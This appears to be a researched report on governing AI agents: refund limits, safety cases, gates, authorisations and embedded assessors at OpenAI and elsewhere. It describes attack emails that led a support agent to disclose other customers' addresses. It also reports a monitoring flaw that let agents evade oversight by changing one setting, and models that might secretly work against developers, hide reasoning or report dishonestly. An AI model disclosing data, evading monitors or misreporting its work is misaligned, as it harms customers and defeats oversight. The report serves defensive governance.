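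In the adversarial test, 0.3% of the emails exposed another customer's address. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 26% chance of getting at least one address, and one who sends 1,000 has a 95% chance. Averaging these disclosures with the refund results would let correct refunds offset them, even though correct refunds can't undo a disclosure.

AWS adds other checks to the score. A new version of an agent can't go live if it makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. The system also plants test cases in live traffic and checks which tools the agent used and in what order. But an agent can reveal a stranger's address while using the right tools in the right order, since it only has to look up a record and then send a message. To prevent this, the company would have to write a policy that limits each lookup to the customer who wrote in.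 AWS's gateway could enforce such a policy because it examines the details of each request.

### Readiness levels

Instead of a total, an assessor can give each control a level and require a minimum. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report published in July, proposes this for company agents. The framework has 12 dimensions, including identity and authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour after a failure. An assessor places the agent at one of five levels on each:

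- 0, Uncontrolled: the control is absent or unknown.
- 1, Manual: it depends on people.
- 2, Defined: a document describes it, but software doesn't apply it consistently.
- 3, Enforced: software applies it while the agent runs.
- 4, Assured: the company also monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay past decisions.

Before production, an agent should reach level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension. A high level on one can't make up for a low level on another. A second scale describes how much the agent may do, from experimenting in a sandbox to running approved workflows alone. The support agent is currently "Supervised" because it prepares actions for a person to approve. Granting the request would make it "Controlled", and it would execute limited actions by itself. Sure advises most companies to start at or below the Supervised level.

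Levels are easier to check than percentages. A support manager and an auditor may disagree about whether an agent deserves 84 or 91 for compliance, but both can check whether software blocks a forbidden payment or a document only prohibits it. Replit's customer protected a live database with only an instruction, which would be level 2 at best.

Sure also calls for proof that the system checked an action before the action took effect. In one example, an agent is asked to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and record why. Testers then add the approval and replay the same request, which should now go through. The second step matters because a system that refused everything would pass a test made only of forbidden requests. The support company could run the same test with a refund request,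 first without a matching order and then with one.

Sure reports no field test of the framework and describes the report's cases as illustrative scenarios. A table comparing one agent's levels with and without CAGE-1 controls therefore doesn't contain measurements, although one column is headed "Observed difference". Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents with different stakes to see whether it raises the right questions. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether agents with high levels cause less harm. To find that out, someone would have to follow agents with high and low levels for months and compare their incidents.

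A level describes the kind of control placed on an agent, not how much harm that control allows. A $200 refund limit and a $2 million one are both level 3 if software enforces them. A single level for a whole dimension can also hide differences between tools. The support company's refund tool is at level 3 because the payment system enforces the limits, but its database lookup is at level 2 or lower because nothing enforces the written rule against opening other customers' records. Both tools belong to the tool safety dimension, and an assessor who averaged their levels or looked only at refunds would miss the dangerous one, so a dimension should be given the lowest level found within it.

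### Gates

An expansion gate is a set of conditions that a company must meet before an agent's access, authority or autonomy grows. In the version in OpenAI's August guide, the company first documents:

- credible ways the agent could fail or be abused;
- what can influence its decisions;
- which sensitive actions need approval.

Under the guide, the security team should also understand what additional authority the agent will get, confirm that someone has approved it, and make sure monitoring and recovery will still work after the change. A company with no way to recover from a mistake would not meet this standard, even if its pilot had gone perfectly.

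A company could satisfy most of this by completing documents, because OpenAI doesn't specify what the tests must show. The support company has to add its own pass marks, and it can apply them separately to the two things the team wants:

| Condition | Paying refunds alone | Sending replies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software keeps the worst outcome within what the company can accept | Pass, if the payment system also enforces a daily total | Fail: any record can reach a stranger |
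| Testers have confirmed that limit where the effect occurs | Pass for the limits per order; the daily total still needs a test | Fail: there is no limit to test |
| Staff can stop the agent before the harm becomes unacceptable | Pass, with the daily total | Fail: a single email is enough |
| An audited record covers this kind of case | Pass for lost parcels only | Fail: 24 drafts in 3,000 had serious errors |

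The two halves of the request get different answers, which a single score for the whole agent can't give.

Badly chosen pass marks can reward weak testing. Suppose an agent passes only if no attack succeeds, and each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding. The agent has about a 90% chance of passing a test with ten independent attacks but only about a 5% chance with 300, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to run only ten. The company therefore has to specify how many attacks testers will make and what kind.

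Gates also treat a system that narrowly fails a condition the same as one that fails it badly. If the list has 40 conditions, a trivial one can delay a useful agent for months, and staff will start looking for ways around the list. A system can also pass every condition and still pose an unacceptable total risk. Five independent risks that each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year create about a 5% chance of serious harm that year.

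AI laboratories use gates too. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which leaves a lot to judgement. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at honest reporting and at staying within its authorisation, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Any improvement elsewhere didn't make up for this. But OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its weaker reporting, so getting worse on one measure doesn't always block a release.

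### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own process describes three stages. In research, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI relies on different protections at each one:

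| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox, with no live internet during training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

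OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment during training, so it limits what the model can reach. Employees can't do much real work with a model locked in a sandbox, so OpenAI has to loosen the restrictions in the next stage. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on OpenAI's account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the main concerns at that stage are that a model might bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

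As access widens, safety depends more on how the model behaves. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known failures, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. Each has limits, but the company considers them stronger together.

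One OpenAI study compared tests with real use for models that often try to work out what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI because people usually expect better behaviour under observation. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help a company choose between two models even if they gave the wrong failure rate for both.

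OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can detect a model's mistakes or misconduct. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Detection is only useful if someone can then stop the model. In September, that took hours after the automatic stop failed. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual projects don't have to build their own switches. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

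At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its internal advisory group may review that judgement, and a board committee oversees it. Passing a checklist can't establish whether several imperfect protections are sufficient together, so someone has to explain how they support one another.

### Safety cases

A safety case is that explanation in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but the debate about using them for the most capable AI systems is recent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of such systems should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough to develop or deploy.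 The paper doesn't cover companies that build products on other firms' models, but the support company can use the same form of argument.

The author starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A current example comes from Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16, 2026 to assess its models from inside the company. As thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will test four claims:

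- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record without any attempts is much weaker evidence if the model can hide its reasoning. A weighted score would give points for each claim separately, whereas someone writing an argument has to explain how the claims are connected. The best reason to write a safety case is that readers can then find the claim that everything else depends on and challenge it.

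thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that the four organisations get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore see a claim and a conclusion without everything in between.

Safety cases are easy to write badly, because the people who want to go ahead usually write them and a fluent argument can leave out the most important path to harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, offers early guidelines. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

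The documents should cover the model's conduct, its containment and the monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples of such measures. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors that do. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. A serious alert should automatically pause the run before the run does harm, and should reach a person on call.

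To counter bias in the safety case's author, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for gaps in the case and estimates the risk separately, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

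OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that its own don't yet meet the standard of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It says that this rigor is hard to achieve because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence about one model may therefore miss something that only its successor can do.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, uses the same comparison to criticize AI laboratories. He argues that they need the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, and that launches come too fast for enough care, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, better documents won't be enough, because a team under pressure to launch can write a dissent report that nobody takes seriously.

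The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines also cover only training, not internal use or release to customers. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, among other processes, and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The support company can make an easier argument than OpenAI can. It can claim that wrongful refunds will never exceed a fixed sum per day, and support this with tests of ordinary payment software, without having to show that the model is trustworthy.

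### The decision on the support agent

The company applies the gate to each part of the request and writes a short safety case for the part that passes. The safety case mainly claims that wrongful refunds for lost parcels can't cost more than $5,000 a day, a loss the company can bear. The company expects about 100 legitimate claims a day, averaging $40, so the $5,000 limit leaves enough room to pay the expected daily total of about $4,000.

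The argument has three steps. The payment system pays only for a paid order that the carrier reports as lost, and only to the card used for the order. It caps payment for each order at the order's cost or $200, whichever is lower, and total payments at $5,000 a day. The agent has no other way to move money. The company has tested the order, card and $200 checks by sending forbidden requests straight to the payment system, and is now testing the carrier check and the daily total the same way.

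An employee from another team writes the dissent report. She finds that the payment software also has a bulk-refund tool, which nobody tested. Testers try the tool with the agent's credential, and it works. The company removes that permission and repeats the test before continuing.

She also objects that the pilot covered only lost parcels, where the carrier's records establish most of the facts. The pilot provides almost no evidence about damaged goods or disputes over quality, which need more judgement. The payment checks would not stop the agent from treating a false report of a broken lamp as true.

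The company grants part of the request for 60 days. OpenAI recommends time-limited grants over permanent ones, and the pilot's narrow coverage is a good reason to follow that advice here. The decision is:

| Decision | Finding behind it | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays refunds of up to $200 for lost parcels without approval | The payment system refused every forbidden refund | One forbidden payment in the ledger suspends the grant |
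| The payment system enforces a daily total of $5,000 | In the 12 minutes that the drill took, the agent could pay out $24,000 at ten refunds a minute | Drills that end payments within two minutes would support a higher total |
| A person approves all other refunds | The pilot covered only lost parcels | A clean, audited pilot for another kind of complaint would extend the grant to that kind |
| A person approves every reply that the agent writes | Three attack emails exposed another customer's address, and 24 drafts had serious errors | Tests showing that the agent can't open other customers' records would permit a trial of simple replies |
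| The database account loses access to all records except that of the customer who wrote in | The map shows an open path even under today's arrangement | A task that needs more than one record would need its own request and its own tests |

In the last row, the company removes access that the agent already has. It does this first because, whatever happens to the refunds, a tired reviewer could miss a stranger's address in tomorrow's drafts.

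The support team also gets a small step toward what it wanted. When the agent pays a refund, ordinary software emails a standard confirmation to the address on the order, with the order number and amount filled in from the payment system. The agent writes none of the text, so an attacker can't use the message to carry data out.

The pilot's good results have a limited effect on this decision. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 refunds without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1%. One error would have raised it to about 0.16%, and the company would still have let the AI issue refunds because the payment system limits the cost of errors. Even 30,000 error-free refunds wouldn't have justified letting it send replies without review, because refunds provide no evidence about what its replies might disclose.

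A more resistant model wouldn't be enough either. Even if it cut the disclosure rate from 0.3% to 0.03%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would still have a 26% chance of success. Restricting the database account would reduce the risk far more. After that change, the company would repeat the adversarial test, including the three emails that worked, and check that the agent can send replies only to the customer's own address.

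Even then, reviewers were correcting serious errors in 0.8% of drafts, so sending drafts without review would mean eight bad replies in every 1,000. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but a mistaken promise of compensation might bind the company. The company could therefore start by letting the agent answer questions about delivery dates without review, while a person keeps checking all its other replies.

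The support team can object that its staff will still read nearly as many drafts as before, and that people also send letters to the wrong customer. The second point is fair, and the company should measure how often that happens. But an attacker can reuse an email that works, which makes the agent's errors easier to exploit. The security manager may object that an agent outsiders can manipulate shouldn't handle money at all. The test results address much of that objection, because the payment system blocked both the one refund that an attacker got the agent to request and the requests that testers sent directly, as if they fully controlled the agent.

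The tests could still have missed a flaw in the payment software. The limit on total daily refunds caps the loss on any one day, but a flaw that nobody noticed for 60 days could cost $300,000. An employee therefore compares each day's refunds with the carrier's list of lost parcels and stops the agent if any don't match. If no errors are found, the company will have about 6,000 more audited refunds when the grant ends, enough to put the upper bound on the error rate for lost-parcel refunds at about 0.05%.

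## Who approves, what risk they accept and when approval ends

Even with the controls on the support agent, a flaw in the payment software could cost the company up to $5,000 a day, and a hurried reviewer could approve a draft containing a stranger's address. This remaining risk is called residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it on the company's behalf.

### The authorisation to operate

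US federal agencies have a long-established procedure for this decision, the authorisation to operate, which NIST describes in Special Publication 800-37. Before an agency runs an information system, a senior employee called the authorising official has to sign for it. Deputies can prepare the decision, but only the official can sign.

The official reads three main documents. The security plan describes the system and its controls, and the assessors' report records which controls work. The plan of action and milestones lists each weakness the agency hasn't fixed, with the work needed and a completion date. The official then weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the system and either refuses authorisation or grants it with conditions and usually an end date.

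Under the procedure, an assessor identifies weaknesses and a separate official decides whether to accept the risk. An assessor who also made the decision might understate a weakness to avoid blocking a popular system. An official who refuses approval has to answer for the work that won't get done, so they can't avoid responsibility by refusing.

The dated plan is the weak point because repairs get postponed. Each time an agency postpones one, it accepts the weakness for longer, possibly without anyone deciding to. The support company can avoid this by setting a consequence for missing each date. For example, it could allow 30 days to cut the time needed to stop payments from 12 minutes to two. If it missed that date, the agent's daily refund limit would drop from $5,000 to $2,000 and staff would approve the remaining refunds.

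NIST's recent work on agents mostly adds to what assessors check. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, which are sets of security controls selected and adapted from its existing catalogue. One planned overlay covers single agents and another covers groups of agents working together. Its 2026 concept paper on agent identity looks at how to link an agent's actions to the person it acts for. None of this changes who decides, so an agency would still need an official's signature before running an agent.

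### Who signs in a company

Most companies have no authorising official, so they have to choose someone. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for the outcome. The chief information security officer (CISO) should answer for what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly staff can stop it. He warns that when nobody else is named, security teams end up responsible for business decisions by default.

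John White disagrees in Help Net Security's *Security at AI speed* (2026). He argues that the CISO remains accountable for the outcome when an agent acts at scale, and also for failing to adopt AI where it would help. The second point suits his employer, Torq, which sells AI agents to security teams. But White is talking largely about agents that do security work. The CISO is the business leader for those agents, so the CISO is accountable under both views.

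Nandakumara's division suits the support agent better. The head of support benefits from automatic refunds, so she should answer for the wrongful ones. If the CISO had to answer for them instead, he would get none of the benefit and would have good reason to refuse every request.

The head of support shouldn't have the only say, though. A wrongful refund costs the company money, but disclosing a customer's address harms someone who never agreed to the risk. The CISO therefore needs the power to enforce the limits and stop the agent without the head of support's permission. If they disagree about a limit, someone senior to both should decide and record the reasons.

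White also describes accepting a risk for a limited time. When he worked with retailers, delaying a launch to add a new control could have cost substantial revenue during a peak trading period, so the business went ahead with closer monitoring and a deadline for the repair. This approach is reasonable for the refunds, because the daily total limits the loss while the company waits for the repair. It would be a poor choice for the replies, because a leaked address can't be recovered even if monitoring detects the leak.

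Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott of the data-security company Immuta argues for least privilege at each handover, so that the second agent doesn't inherit all the first one's permissions. The person who signs for the first agent should therefore also approve which other agents it can use. Otherwise, an employee could connect it to an agent whose wider permissions nobody has assessed for this work.

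### One finding for two readers

The engineers who repair a weakness and the person who signs need different information about it. In the support company's adversarial test, 3 of 1,000 attack emails put another customer's address in a draft. Before the company restricts the database account, the assessor could report that finding like this:

| Reader | What they need | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|---|
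| Engineers | A path they can reproduce | The three emails, the model version, the agent's instructions, and how often each email works in 100 replays |
| Engineers | The control that failed | The database returns any customer's record to the agent's account |
| Engineers | Conditions for a retest | The database refuses direct requests for other customers' records, and 100 replays of each email expose none |
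| Person who signs | Worst completed effect | If the agent sends replies alone, a stranger receives a customer's address, and nobody can undo it |
| Person who signs | Likelihood and its uncertainty | About 0.3% per attack email; plausibly 0.06% to 0.9% |
| Person who signs | Cost of delay | About $1,000 a day in staff time to keep reviewing 1,000 replies |
| Person who signs | Owner | The head of support for the outcome; the CISO for the database limit |
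| Person who signs | Way to stop | Block outgoing mail from the agent's account, then revoke its database credential |

If the engineers change something and replay each email only once, they could easily mistake luck for a repair.

An attacker who sends 100 emails has an estimated 26% chance of success, but the plausible range is about 6% to 58%. A leader who sees only the 0.3% success rate per email might treat the risk as negligible, and one who sees only the 26% might think the test was more precise than it was.

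If the repair and retest take two weeks, waiting costs about $14,000, assuming two minutes per reply at $30 an hour. With this estimate, the head of support can compare a known, temporary expense with an irreversible harm to customers, which she couldn't do if the report only rated the finding "high".

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI also separates advice from the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, receives one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

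This resembles the federal procedure, but a federal official doesn't usually gain revenue by approving a system. OpenAI's leaders face strong commercial pressure to launch, and they can overrule their advisers. The board committee is the main internal check on them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

How well that check works depends on the committee's staff and information. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire staff and play a strong role. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, has since appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He had worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. An expert member can ask better questions but still needs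 someone to collect the evidence.

OpenAI's central Preparedness team, which evaluated severe risks, has done much of that work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved senior employees elsewhere. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and said that research leaders for each field of risk reported to its head of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which account better describes how the work gets done.

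eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim, and OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But one such decision doesn't show how often OpenAI's leaders follow their advisers. To find that out, someone would need to see the internal recommendations.

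### Assessors inside the laboratory

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent assessors should work inside AI laboratories with access like employees'. Outside testers usually send a model requests and study its answers. They can't see which tools the laboratory's own agents use, what permissions those agents have or whether anyone reads the alerts.

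The best evidence for the proposal comes from Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors internal agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing a single setting removed the label and let an agent avoid monitoring. METR also found that the system missed the work of subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. METR considered the labelling flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so ordinary outside tests would probably have missed it.

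Charnock and colleagues want assessors to cover at least three areas:

- monitoring, including whether alerts reach a person in time to prevent harm;
- security controls, including whether agents can escape their sandboxes or obtain credentials they don't need;
- alignment, including how models behave during training and whether today's methods will work on the next models.

Assessors would test live systems, interview staff and read internal records, then compare the results. For example, they might read that monitoring covers all agents, but learn of an exception from an engineer and find out how to exploit it through testing.

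Laboratories reasonably object that an assessor may learn how a company trains its models and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on copying and a waiting period before an assessor can work for a rival. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. With a strict waiting period, an assessor might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee who can change jobs freely.

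Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could also order companies to hand over an assessor's notes. A company that refuses assessors avoids creating such notes, so while assessments are voluntary, the more careful company may take on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

Capture is the danger that assessors come to share the laboratory's views because they depend on it for work or become friendly with its staff. Rotating assessors would help, but each new person would have to learn the systems, and few people have the skills. Charnock et al. also suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the laboratory review the findings. This seems more practical, although those reviewers may depend on the same contract. At a minimum, assessors need control over the final report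 and fees that don't depend on the result.

OpenAI's first agreements fall well short of the proposal. Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi describes, make the difference clear:

| | Proposal | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access to staff | Like that of the laboratory's own risk assessors | Free discussion only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
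| Reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Two |
| Use of interviews | Compared with tests and records | Published only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |

Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. That gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, but readers still won't learn what the employee said.

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews with employees because they reveal what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

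The access is still considerable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models among the material that assessors may receive, depending on their task. This material should be enough to find serious technical faults. It is less useful for finding out whether managers ignored a warning, because evidence of that is more likely to be in messages and conversations.

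Charnock and colleagues also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the laboratory's response, and unresolved concerns to go to the board. Otherwise, an assessor could find a serious fault and the laboratory could ignore it. They would eventually send the most serious cases to a government body, but admit that laboratories may not agree to this voluntarily.

The support company can apply the same principle without a resident inspector. Its assessor should report to the person who signs, and the support team shouldn't be able to choose the tests or edit the findings. An employee from another department can do much of this work, as the employee who wrote the dissent report did when she found the bulk-refund tool.

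### What governments ask for

In joint guidance published on May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies ask organisations to introduce agents gradually, restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they also want people to keep approving high-impact actions, and they treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity governance. A company can therefore use its existing approval procedure for agents, if the procedure covers what agents do as well as who can log in.

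In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy, privileges or scope. That supports letting the agent start with refunds for lost parcels. The guidance gives no number of error-free refunds that would justify the next step, so the company still has to set one.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to do four things:

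- assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can reach;
- make people meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints where someone has to approve an action;
- use technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards;
- give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

The Singapore framework focuses more on dividing responsibility among managers, product teams, security staff and outside suppliers. That would help the support company, which depends on other firms for its model, payment system and mail service.

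Neither document legally binds a private company such as the support company, although a customer could write the recommendations into a contract. Existing duties still apply when a company uses an agent. For example, privacy law covers emails sent by an agent, and Nandakumara says financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect firms to name a person who answers for AI outcomes. The federal authorisation procedure is binding on US agencies, and a private company can choose to follow it.

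### When an approval ends

An approval covers the agent that the assessor examined, in the conditions the assessor examined. A re-review trigger is a change or event that ends the approval and requires a new assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest several for laboratories, including a large gain in capability, new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident and evidence that a control has failed. The support company could use these:

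| Trigger | Evidence that no longer holds | Access until the review |
|---|---|---|
| New model, including a supplier's update | Attack tests and the pilot's error rate | Staff approve every refund |
| New tool | The map of attack paths | The tool stays off |
| New kind of data | The map, and tests of what replies can disclose | The agent can't open the data |
| New user group, such as a second brand | The pilot and the reviewers' miss rate | The agent only drafts for the new group |
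| More autonomy | Any result that relied on a person catching errors | Autonomy stays at its present level |
| Incident or failed control | Whatever claim the event contradicts | The affected function stops |

A trigger works only if someone notices it. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside assessors often depend on the laboratory to report a change. The support company depends on its model provider in the same way, so their contract should require the provider to give notice of updates. The company should also record the model version, instructions and tool list with each run. Software can compare these with what was approved and withdraw the agent's authority to make payments if anything differs.

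If every change to the agent required a new 60-day pilot, people would avoid improving it or hide what they changed. After correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, the company could instead rerun its saved tests of attack emails and forbidden payments overnight and restore access in the morning if nothing new fails. For a new model, it should also commission new attacks.

An expiry date prompts a review even when nobody has noticed a change, such as customers learning which stories get quick refunds. It works best if software enforces it, because with only a calendar reminder, the agent keeps its access when everyone is too busy to act. If the payment system enforces the date, it will refuse any refund without an employee's approval from day 61. At 100 claims a day and two minutes each, staff would spend about three hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals. That is enough extra work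 to make the support team request a renewal on time, and customers can still get refunds in the meantime.

Renewals can become routine, particularly when there are many. A company with 300 agents on 60-day terms would have to renew five a day, and the people signing would soon stop reading. It could give low-stakes agents one-year terms and keep the short terms for agents that move money or contact customers. Each renewal should list what changed, which incidents occurred and which repairs are late, so the signer has something new to judge.

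Software can safely narrow an agent's access without waiting for a meeting, because a mistaken restriction usually only wastes some staff time. But if the agent could get its refund authority back automatically after a week without incidents, an attacker would only have to wait. The company should therefore require the head of support to sign again before access is restored, and the CISO to confirm that the limits work.
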